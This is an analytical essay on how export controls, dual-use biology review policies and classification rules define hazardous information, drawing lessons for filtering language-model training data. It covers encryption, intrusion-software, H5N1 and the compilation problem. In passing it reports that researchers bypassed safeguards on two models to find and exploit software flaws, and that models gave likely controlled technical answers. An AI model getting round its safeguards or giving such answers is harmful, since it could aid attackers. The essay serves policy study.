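In the early 1990s, the Munitions List covered most encryption software. In 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. The Department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its authority. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same source code. The Department ruled that the disk was a defense article because it stored each program as a separate file that a user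 could readily compile into working software.

Karn sued and lost in a federal district court in 1996. The judge held that the law barred courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the list, and rejected Karn's free-speech claim. An appeals court sent the case back after the government moved most encryption to the EAR at the end of that year.

Two other challengers did better. As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program and a paper describing it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on his speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce told him he could export a printed chapter containing code but needed a license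 for the programs in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and returned his case to the lower court to consider the new rules, which let people publish encryption source code online without prior review if they notified the government.

This boundary failed because it depended on whether the code was printed or electronic. Officials had a reason to treat print differently, since retyping hundreds of pages of code takes time and introduces errors, but the obstacle was small. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, exported its source code as printed books and scanned the pages in Norway to produce a working copy.

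BIS's August 2026 text still distinguishes print from electronic form in one case. A note excludes a printed book of encryption source code from the EAR, but the same code in electronic form remains covered unless it qualifies for another exclusion. A newer exception for firearms uses a better test than whether something is on paper. Files for producing certain guns stay under control even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. With such a file, the machine does much of the work that a description would leave to the reader. WMDP's rating rule for cybersecurity text similarly kept in the forget set only passages with enough detail to act on.

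The medium makes almost no difference for a language model. Training turns a scanned book and a code repository into the same kind of tokens, and a model that has learned a method from prose may be able to write the program. A specification that removed the code but kept the textbook would therefore repeat the State Department's mistake.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export lists, added an entry on surveillance tools. Companies had been selling governments software for breaking into the phones and computers of dissidents, and the members wanted to control that trade. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that extracts data, alters data, or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The entry controlled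 the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

The definition fit the surveillance products, but it also fit a great deal of defensive work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small program that exploits it, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. An explanation of that program could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need a license to report the bug to a manufacturer in another country.

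BIS proposed a rule to implement the entry in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many from security companies and researchers who objected to its breadth. BIS did not finalize the proposal, and the United States renegotiated the entry with the other members. In 2017 the members excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and narrowed the wording on software that operates intrusion tools so that it covers only command and control. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, with a license exception that covers most cybersecurity exports but not those to some destinations and government users. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

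The entry failed because it left out purpose, which made it too broad. A better technical description could not have fixed it, because attack and defense use the same techniques. The revision had to add the purpose and the recipient. BIS now defines vulnerability disclosure as sharing a vulnerability with those responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it.

That repair is little help in labeling training text, because a page explaining a flaw reads the same whether its author wrote it for the manufacturer or for someone breaking into networks. The labeler also cannot know who will later ask the model about it. WMDP tried to get around this by searching for phrases about offensive security, but that search depends on authors describing their work as offensive. Where two uses share all their technical content, a developer may do better to restrict access to the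 model than to remove the knowledge from it. Moonshot could not do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to release the weights to everyone.

### A professor's contract

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to use plasma (electrically charged gas) to control the flight of military drones. Two of his graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, had access to project data, and in 2006 he took related documents to China. The university's export control officer had told him that the project fell under the ITAR. A jury convicted him in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting without a license, and he received a four-year sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Roth* in 2011.

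Roth argued on appeal that the Munitions List did not yet cover the project's data. The court disagreed, and also held that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew the particular data was on the list, only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. This requirement gives some protection to a scientist who misreads the rules in good faith, but it did not help Roth, who had ignored a warning.

This case tests the definition's exemption for fundamental research. Plasma aerodynamics is an ordinary academic subject, and one would expect the exemption to apply in a university laboratory. It did not cover this project because the contract limited who could see the results. If a second laboratory had made the same measurements with unrestricted funding and planned to publish them, its students could have come from any country. The exemption depends on where the information came from and what its owners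 promised, so one table of numbers can be controlled while an identical table is exempt.

This is less clearly a failure of the rule than the floppy disk case was. A rule based on a contract's terms is more predictable than one based on how dangerous the data seems, because whoever signs the contract can read them. But those terms don't show how hazardous the data is. An AI developer could fairly easily filter its data by source, for example by excluding reports marked for restricted distribution, and probably should, but that would leave in every hazardous paper from an open laboratory.

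### The Dutch license dispute

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam wrote a paper about H5N1 influenza that set off an international argument over whether journals should publish it. The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, would count as exporting controlled technology under European dual-use rules. He applied for a license under protest, received it in April 2012, and published the paper that June.

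Erasmus challenged the license requirement. The European rules exempt information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they define as work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily at a practical goal. In 2013 a Dutch district court held that neither exemption applied. It reasoned that, even if the methods were known, the results were new and the paper was not yet public. It also found that the research had a practical aim because it was meant to help the world prepare for a pandemic. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that judgment on procedural grounds without deciding whether Fouchier had needed the license.

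Both exemptions failed when they were most needed. If only information that is already public is exempt, publishing new information can require permission. US regulators had already addressed this problem. Under an official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a scientist does not need a license to send a paper in a controlled field to a publisher abroad, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The current text has the same effect because it counts a manuscript as published once its author submits it to a journal intending to make it public.

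The research exemption failed because it depended on the purpose of the research. Most virologists hope their work will help someone, and they say so in grant applications. Under the district court's reading, a scientist's claim to be doing basic research became weaker the better she explained the experiment's public benefit. A labeler who has to judge whether a paper is "basic" or "applied" would face the same problem, because many papers on dangerous pathogens open with a paragraph about vaccines.

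### What the rules do well

These disputes are not representative, because people do not sue over rules that work. Most exporters can look up their product in the lists and find a number that settles whether it is controlled. A control on certain valves, for instance, specifies a size, a type of seal and a percentage of nickel. Two engineers who apply it to the same valve should get the same answer, whereas two experts judging whether a paper is dangerous might not.

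When a control list entry is unclear, an exporter can ask the government about it before exporting. The State Department rules on whether an item belongs on the Munitions List, and BIS classifies items and gives advisory opinions. Karn received written rulings on two specific objects before he exported anything, so a court and the public could see that the rulings contradicted each other. AI developers have no equivalent process for telling a researcher whether their filters would remove her paper.

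Export rules can allow people to share controlled technology with some recipients but not others. Bloomfield and colleagues report that no license is needed to share some controlled biological technology with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls against chemical and biological weapons. For others, either agency can license repeated transfers to named people over several years. Removing knowledge from a model withholds it from every user, unless the developer keeps a second version for approved users.

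Asking BIS in advance makes the rules only partly predictable. Its advisory opinions do not settle whether an item is subject to the EAR, and a first license can take a month or more. Asking also depends on the agency responding, and in November 2026 *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) described a Commerce Department that was emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

### AI models under the export rules

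The rules apply to information whatever its source, so a language model's output can in principle be technical data. The Law Reform Institute, a nonprofit, tested this with a specialist who had previously worked on Munitions List rulings for the State Department. Its staff describe the test in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. They asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to defeat safeguards. Each model produced information that was probably ITAR-controlled in at least one category of defense article. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so the test doesn't establish that they were correct.

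Just Security gives three reasons why training a model only on public text may not exempt its answers from export controls. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contained. Some public web pages may meet the EAR's test for publication but not the ITAR's narrower list of channels. And an answer to one user is a private communication, not a release to the public. The first reason is the most serious for anyone drawing a boundary document by document, because a model could produce a controlled answer from documents that are each uncontrolled.

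The same article found that neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on outputs. What officials have issued since 2025 mostly concerns other parts of the system:

| Date | Action | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Advanced chips, and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| May 2025 | BIS guidance on training | Access to advanced chips when the exporter knows the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence |
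| June 2026 | Letter to Anthropic | All foreign access to two named models |
| November 2026 | BIS rule on remote access | Advanced chips in data centers abroad; also repealed the Diffusion Rule |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the threshold in the first row, which was based on computation rather than content, so a large model trained only on poetry would have crossed it but a small one trained on weapons manuals would not. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule's repeal removed the Control List entry for model weights. The May 2025 guidance from BIS (2025) instead depends on purpose, and therefore on what the exporter knows about the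 customer.

The letter Commerce sent on June 12, 2026 went furthest, requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce had heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

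The letter lacked the limits that make export rules usable. Controlled technology is supposed to be information required for some item, but the letter named no item for which the models were required, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had concluded in three opinions, on which cloud companies had relied since 2009, that using software remotely was not an export. And because the letter set no threshold, it applied to a model's help with a job application as fully as to its help with an attack. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical parameters that concern it in a temporary category of the Control List, which would at least show other developers what is controlled.

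Export rules can also restrict the people who define what to remove from a model. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* gives a practitioner's view that a data set derived from controlled defense systems may itself be technical data. Many of the best biosecurity testers are foreign nationals, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that sharing test prompts or results with them can be a deemed export, even within one company. The usual exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia don't apply to the ITAR's category of biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues propose official guidance and a narrow safe harbor for approved evaluators. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general authorizations to do such testing.

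Published papers are outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so a team that builds its forget set from them largely avoids licensing problems. If the team instead pays experts to write new and more precise examples of what to remove, it may create controlled technology that it cannot show to some of its foreign reviewers without a license.

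## Why did review of dual-use biology move from a list of pathogens to a judgment of consequences?

Reviewers of dual-use biology often have to decide whether an experiment is too dangerous before anyone has done it, whereas export officials and classifiers mostly rule on information that already exists. US advisers and officials began in 2004 by defining which types of experiment need this review, later added a short list of pathogens, and in July 2026 dropped the list and told scientists to judge the possible consequences instead.

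### A result its authors did not expect

In 2001, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra published a study of mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people. They were trying to turn it into a contraceptive to control plagues of mice, but the altered virus unexpectedly killed mice that were naturally resistant to the disease, along with some vaccinated ones. The paper alarmed biosecurity specialists because a similar change might make a human virus more dangerous.

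Reviewers would not have flagged the project by checking a list of dangerous human pathogens or by asking about its purpose. It is less clear whether a good reviewer could have foreseen the result. Two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later that year that earlier research had made it predictable. If so, experts with the right background might have foreseen it, although the people who knew the project best did not.

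The mousepox study was one of the cases behind *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report by a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink report described seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that should go to reviewers before they begin. Five would make a pathogen more harmful or harder to control, by defeating a vaccine, conferring resistance to useful drugs, raising virulence, raising transmissibility, or changing which species it infects. The other two would help a pathogen escape detection or help someone turn an agent into a weapon. None of the seven is limited to a named pathogen, so they could cover mousepox. But when the Canberra team applied for its grant, it would have said that its experiment fit none of them.

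The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), as the committee had recommended. In 2007 the board proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC). Research qualified if, on current understanding, people could reasonably anticipate that others might directly misapply its results to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" keeps the definition from covering most of microbiology, since an attacker could make indirect use of almost any laboratory technique. The reference to current understanding excuses scientists who could not reasonably have foreseen how their results might be misused.

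### Two papers on bird flu

For several years, no federal rule required anyone to apply this definition to a research proposal. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. Both groups had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects.

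These experiments fit the Fink report's categories on transmissibility and host range, and H5N1 was already on a government list of pathogens that laboratories had to register to handle. The problem was timing, because the board first considered the work after both groups had finished it and written it up.

In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work until January 2013, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and favored publishing both, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, which was also the subject of the Dutch export-license dispute.

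The reversal is an imperfect test of whether experts judge consistently, because the manuscripts had changed, the board had new information, and officials had failed to find a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. Still, the 18 voters had read the same revised paper by Fouchier, and six of them disagreed with the rest about whether it was safe to publish.

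### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government issued its first DURC policy on March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting. A companion policy for universities and other institutions followed in 2014. The two policies covered only research that met three conditions. It had to involve one of 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola, smallpox and highly pathogenic bird flu. It had to produce, aim to produce, or be reasonably likely to produce one of seven effects. And it had to meet the definition of DURC, which officials had by then narrowed to significant threats with broad consequences.

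The seven effects resemble the Fink report's seven experiments, with some changes:

| Fink report, 2004 | Policies of 2012 and 2014 |
|---|---|
| Makes a vaccine ineffective | Disrupts immunity or a vaccine without clinical or agricultural justification |
| Confers resistance to useful drugs | Confers resistance to treatments or preventives, or helps the agent evade detection |
| Helps a pathogen evade detection | (part of the effect above) |
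| Raises virulence | Enhances the agent's harmful consequences |
| Raises transmissibility | Raises stability, transmissibility or ability to spread |
| Alters host range | Alters host range, or which tissues the agent infects |
| Enables weaponization | (no equivalent) |
| (no equivalent) | Makes a host population more susceptible |
| (no equivalent) | Recreates an extinct or eradicated agent on the list |

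The list of agents was an easy first test. A laboratory working on yeast could stop there, and two people checking the same freezer would reach the same answer. These policies always included a judgment about effects and consequences, on which people disagree, but only the few laboratories that handled a listed agent had to make it.

That arrangement failed with horsepox. In 2017, news spread that David Evans's group at the University of Alberta had recreated the virus, which scientists believed was extinct in nature. Horsepox is not thought to be much of a threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared the project would encourage or help someone to recreate smallpox too. The work matched the last effect in the table except for the words "on the list", because the 15 agents included smallpox but not horsepox.

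The horsepox project was also in Canada, and the money came from Tonix, an American company that hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine. US policy depended on federal funding, so it would not have applied even if horsepox had been on the list. The case is only partly an argument against lists, though people often cite it as one, because a rule based on consequences would also have missed the project if it depended on federal funding.

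### Pathogens defined by what they can do

By then officials had already tried working without a list. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains that gain of function can refer to any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The term therefore covers a great deal of harmless work. Of the roughly 20,000 papers in PubMed that use the phrase in their title or abstract, only 15 describe experiments that meet the federal criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research.

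In January 2017, White House guidance replaced the pause with a review of "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A pathogen qualified if scientists had made it more transmissible or virulent, and it was then likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The guidance did not list pathogens by name. It excluded pathogens found in nature, as well as work on surveillance and vaccines.

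Klotz and Koblentz (2018), in *New pathogen research rules*, summed up the result as "gain of function, loss of clarity". By early 2023 the health department's panel had considered only three projects in five years, and the Government Accountability Office found that the department had set no standard for when someone could "reasonably anticipate" that a project would create such a pathogen. Outsiders can't tell whether this research is rare or scientists and funders were reading the definition narrowly, because there is no record of the projects that nobody referred.

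COVID-19 exposed a different problem. A rule that required both high transmissibility and high virulence might have missed a virus like this one, which kills a small share of those it infects but spreads so easily that it killed millions. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the advisory board's 2022 draft proposed reviewing work on pathogens with lower fatality rates, and that researchers had mixed reactions to it. NSABB (2023) also concluded that reviewers should focus on whether an experiment could produce a pathogen with dangerous characteristics, "not on the specific experimental approach or method". This reasoning fits the mousepox case, in which ordinary methods produced an alarming result.

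### A compromise that hardly took effect

The May 2024 policy combined both approaches. Its first category, DURC, still used a list of agents, but a far longer one. According to NIH, the list included every pathogen and toxin on the government's register of select agents, along with all agents in the highest biosafety risk group and most in the second-highest. The second category covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and had no list.

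Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The people who would have to apply it were less impressed. In October 2024, Gillum, Knight and Vogel held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, which they describe in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025). Participants found key terms undefined or inconsistent. One said that the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this", and another predicted that two institutions would apply the same rules differently.

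The workshop is evidence of confusion, but it does not measure how often institutions would have disagreed, because the organizers invited the participants and did not have them classify actual projects. It does suggest that a longer list helps little if the rest of the rule is vague. Biosafety officers could easily look up an agent, but they struggled to determine what counted as covered work and what a plan to reduce its risks should contain.

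The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and stopping federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defined such research by seven outcomes, taken largely from the 2012 policy. Several experts called its wording vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, though Lipsitch gave it cautious support. NIH soon withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. That July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research the 2024 policy would have covered. The replacement came more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

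### The policy of July 2026

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on July 28, 2026. The document, dated July 20, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and in it OSTP describes the change as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

Federal money may not pay for dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) under any circumstances. Research is DGOF if it passes two tests:

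DGOF = (seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes) and (could result in significant negative societal consequences)

The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects of 2012. The main changes are that recreating any extinct agent now counts, that work to defeat a vaccine is no longer exempt when it has a clinical or agricultural justification, and that a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules. The experiments of concern have therefore stayed much the same for over twenty years, and the large change is the removal of the 15 names.

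The criteria that replaced the named pathogens exclude very little. A "biological agent" is any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, equipment or supplies, which includes bread mold. Some of the outcomes are just as broad. For example, "altering the host range" covers changes that let a virus infect fewer species as well as more. Separating dangerous experiments from ordinary ones therefore depends almost entirely on the second test.

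OSTP defines significant negative societal consequences as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The harm can include an "information hazard", so a result could count because of what others could learn from it, even if the organism in the laboratory poses no threat. Something like the mousepox paper could qualify on this basis. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm. Reviewers might therefore reach different decisions on two experiments with equal potential for harm if one contributes more to countermeasures.

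A second class, "potential DGOF", can receive federal funding after review. It covers research that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Elsewhere, OSTP defines "has the potential" to mean that relevant experts would expect an outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The same standard presumably applies to potential DGOF, although its definition is worded slightly differently.

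On this reading, a highly unlikely outcome needs no review, one with a non-trivial likelihood does, and a substantial risk rules out funding. The policy gives no numbers. A virologist might think there is a one-in-fifty chance that her experiment will make a virus more transmissible. She could reasonably call that non-trivial, which would send her proposal to reviewers, but a colleague who is thinking about a pandemic could just as reasonably call it substantial, which would rule out funding.

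### Who makes the judgment

The scientist in charge of a project first judges whether it is DGOF or potential DGOF, and must attest to that judgment in writing. If it may be either, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution prepare an analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the work, a single independent body for the whole government reviews a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the project from becoming DGOF. This body should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in some urgent cases, and the agency then decides.

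A scientist who finds, after the work has started, that her research may meet the definition of DGOF must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This rule is meant to handle surprises such as the mousepox result, which no review of the proposal would reliably have caught. But it depends on the scientist recognizing what her result means. If she fails to recognize and report it, she can lose her federal funding for up to five years.

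The independent body may also randomly audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which scientists state that their projects are not covered. If ten out of 1,000 attestations were wrong, an audit of 250 would include two or three of the mistakes on average, enough to estimate roughly how many remain. However, the policy sets no minimum number of audits.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country of concern or an institution or individual of concern abroad. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory. Officials will convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. They chose monitoring over a ban on funding, according to Nextgov's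 *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

That exemption makes sense for rules about experiments, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But it makes the policy a poor model for deciding what an AI system should know, because everything a language model produces is exempt. On publishing, the policy only encourages journal editors to consider stricter review of some manuscripts and leaves the decision to them.

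US biosecurity also still uses lists. The policy leaves in place the export rules and the select agent regulations, which require laboratories to register to hold named pathogens and toxins. It also directs officials to draw up a list of entities of concern. Officials still seem to want lists of names where someone needs a quick answer about a shipment, the contents of a freezer or a collaborator.

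### Clarity and breadth

The government defends the policy on grounds of safety and simplicity. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, with researchers, institutions and funders all accountable for doing so. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal health-preparedness agency ASPR, presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

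A single standard is certainly easier to find than four, but it does not seem less subjective. Under the 2012 policy, reviewers started by establishing which agent was in the laboratory, which is a question of fact, while every step of the new definition requires an opinion about what might happen.

ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, calls the definitions broad and the line between DGOF and potential DGOF ambiguous, and says the ban will hinder preparation for outbreaks. It also points out that the penalties are high. That matters more when a rule is vague, because a scientist who can't tell whether her project is covered may drop it. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function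 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

People who work in infection control have mixed opinions of the policy. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes a hospital's director of infection prevention who thinks ending the research undermines the main defense against new threats. A consultant asks what gap another oversight committee would fill. Another specialist describes the policy as an attempt to reduce risk while continuing to support science.

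These are predictions, and the funding pause makes them hard to test. According to ASPR, the government does not intend the policy to impede basic or applied research, and the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Its effect on research will depend on how agencies interpret words like "substantial", which they were supposed to explain in guidance by November 17, 2026. The independent review body was due on October 18, and institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their committees and training. The policy is also inconsistent in places. Agencies have 120 days to issue their guidance according to one passage and 180 according to another, and CITI Program (2026), a training provider, found two different descriptions of which institutions need a committee.

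Missing these deadlines would keep scientists' paused projects on hold for longer. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), work that the agency flagged as potential DGOF stays suspended until both the guidance and the review body exist. Some of these projects had already been paused for more than a year when the policy came out.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a similar change to the agency's general biosafety rules. The rules would extend from work with engineered DNA to all biohazards, and the lists that sort microbes into risk groups would move out of the rules and into supporting material. The lists would still help people decide, and NIH could presumably update them without rewriting the policy.

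### Pathogen names or outcomes in a forget set

The table below applies each rule to the three experiments, regardless of funding. The results reflect a plain reading of the texts, because no reviewer ever ruled on most of these combinations.

| Rule | Mousepox | H5N1 | Horsepox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Only after the result | Covered | Not covered |
| 15 agents, 2012 and 2014 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
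| Pandemic pathogens, 2017 | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Longer list plus pandemic pathogens, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Outcomes and consequences, 2026 | Only after the result, as an information hazard | Covered | Covered if reviewers think the consequences serious enough |

H5N1 is a notorious pathogen, and every rule covers an experiment designed to make it spread. The rules differ on relatives of dangerous viruses and on findings about one virus that someone could apply to another. A developer who builds a forget set from pathogen names should expect it to miss both. A language model may be especially good at applying findings from one virus to another, because its training data also covers the relatives.

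Filtering by name would also remove too much. Foot-and-mouth disease was among the 15 agents listed in the 2012 policy, and farmers and vets need to recognize it. The policy did not interfere with that knowledge, because involving a listed agent was only the first of three conditions and a guide to symptoms would fail the second. A blocklist of virus names applies the first condition without the other two, which helps explain why the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed ordinary medical papers about hepatitis. Names work better for choosing which documents to examine more closely.

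A forget set defined by outcomes would cover unfamiliar pathogens better than a list would. In the locksmiths' case, a list of lock models goes out of date whenever a manufacturer releases a new one, while the criterion "lets a novice open someone else's door" still applies to the new lock. Outcomes are also easier to judge in documents than in proposals. Nobody reading the mousepox team's plans could be sure how the experiment would turn out, but anyone labeling the published paper can read the result. Much of the uncertainty that divides "non-trivial" from "substantial" disappears once the work is done.

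Judging consequences is still difficult. Hospitals publish a lot about drug resistance because they have to treat it, and epidemiologists often write about transmissibility. A labeler who looks only for the seven outcomes would mark much of this as hazardous. She also has to judge whether a passage would help someone cause one of those outcomes, and how bad that would be. The bird flu votes suggest that even specialists will sometimes disagree. An independent review body can spend 90 days on one proposal, but a developer needs a classifier to make the same kind of judgment millions of times, and the classifier will be no more consistent than the examples people gave it.

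Penalties also affect these judgments. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who misses a dangerous result may lose her funding for five years, while one who flags a harmless project loses only time. A developer gives its labelers the same reason to mark doubtful papers as hazardous if it penalizes them for missing hazards but not for removing useful papers.

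## Can permitted facts be combined to recover forbidden ones?

Even if a labeler judges every passage correctly, a model may be able to infer the removed information from the harmless facts that remain. This is called the compilation problem. Filters and export lists do little to prevent it because they apply to each item separately.

Let F be the knowledge a developer removes, K the knowledge the model keeps, and C(K) everything that someone could work out from K, including K itself. Deleting F ensures only that K and F have nothing in common:

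K ∩ F = ∅

The developer needs something stricter, which is that nothing in F follows from K either:

C(K) ∩ F = ∅

Suppose F is the fact that a certain traveler is in Paris, and K includes a map of Europe and her distance from other cities. She is about 340 km from London, which puts her somewhere on a circle around it. She is also about 1,050 km from Madrid, and that circle crosses the London one at two points, Paris and a spot in the English Channel south of Plymouth. If she is on dry land, she must be in Paris. If she might be on a boat, her distance from Berlin, about 880 km, would rule out the Channel.

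Removing the London and Madrid distances would not help much if K contained her distances from a thousand cities, because almost any other pair narrows her location to two points. The developer would have to delete at least 999 of the distances, or delete the map instead. In general, the developer has to remove at least one fact from every combination that yields F. Most of those facts have other uses, so a developer who wants to guarantee that F can't be recovered will tend to remove too much.

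C(K) also depends on who is reasoning. A navigator would find Paris in a minute, while a child with the same map and distances might never find it. C_r(K) denotes what a reasoner can derive from K with resources r, meaning skill, time and tools. C_r(K) grows with r, so a forget set that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for a more capable model this year, even if both learned from the same text.

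### Secrets made of unclassified parts

US classification rules cover secrets that can be revealed by combining unclassified facts. Under a NASA regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that none of them reveals alone. That association or relationship must itself meet the usual standard for classification, set by the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

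Quist, the Oak Ridge classification officer, thought people used this idea too freely, and he distinguished two situations that they often confuse. In the one covered by *Classification of Associations of Information*, a chapter of his treatise, the secret is a link between two things. An off-the-shelf component can never be secret, but its delivery to a contractor that makes only one product, a classified one, may show what is inside that product. If the contractor makes many products, the delivery reveals nothing. A specialist's visit to a secret site can reveal what the site is working on, which is why visitors during the Manhattan Project often traveled under false names. Associations can also explain why the government withholds facts that another country has already published, since publication by an American weapons program would show that those facts had a military use.

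In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist defines a compilation as an orderly collection of existing facts, such as a table of road distances between the cities of a state. He argues that if every item is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance, the collection should be unclassified too. An adversary could collect the same items, so classifying the collection would not protect them.

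Quist's argument rests on what the Department of Energy calls the keystone principle, which forbids dividing classified information so finely that every piece is unclassified. When a compilation does seem to expose a secret, he concludes that someone probably misjudged one of the pieces, and that the classification guide should now classify that piece. To avoid such mistakes, a classifier should assume that the reader is highly qualified in the field and already knows everything unclassified about it. This was a demanding assumption to make about a foreign analyst in 1993, but it is a fairly natural one to make about a language model.

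The keystone principle suggests a simple way to build a forget set, by removing a fact that the hazardous conclusion cannot be reached without. This resembles the EAR's idea of controlling only the techniques "peculiarly responsible" for crossing a threshold. But it works only where such a fact exists. The traveler's distances have no keystone, since any of them can replace any other.

Quist discusses a hypothetical case with the same structure, in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. It is unclear whether a list of 23 or 499 locations would be secret. Some guides dealt with such cases by classifying any list that was "substantially complete", which left each reviewer to decide whether that meant 75% or 99%. Reviewers have no authority to make that decision, and different reviewers would choose different thresholds.

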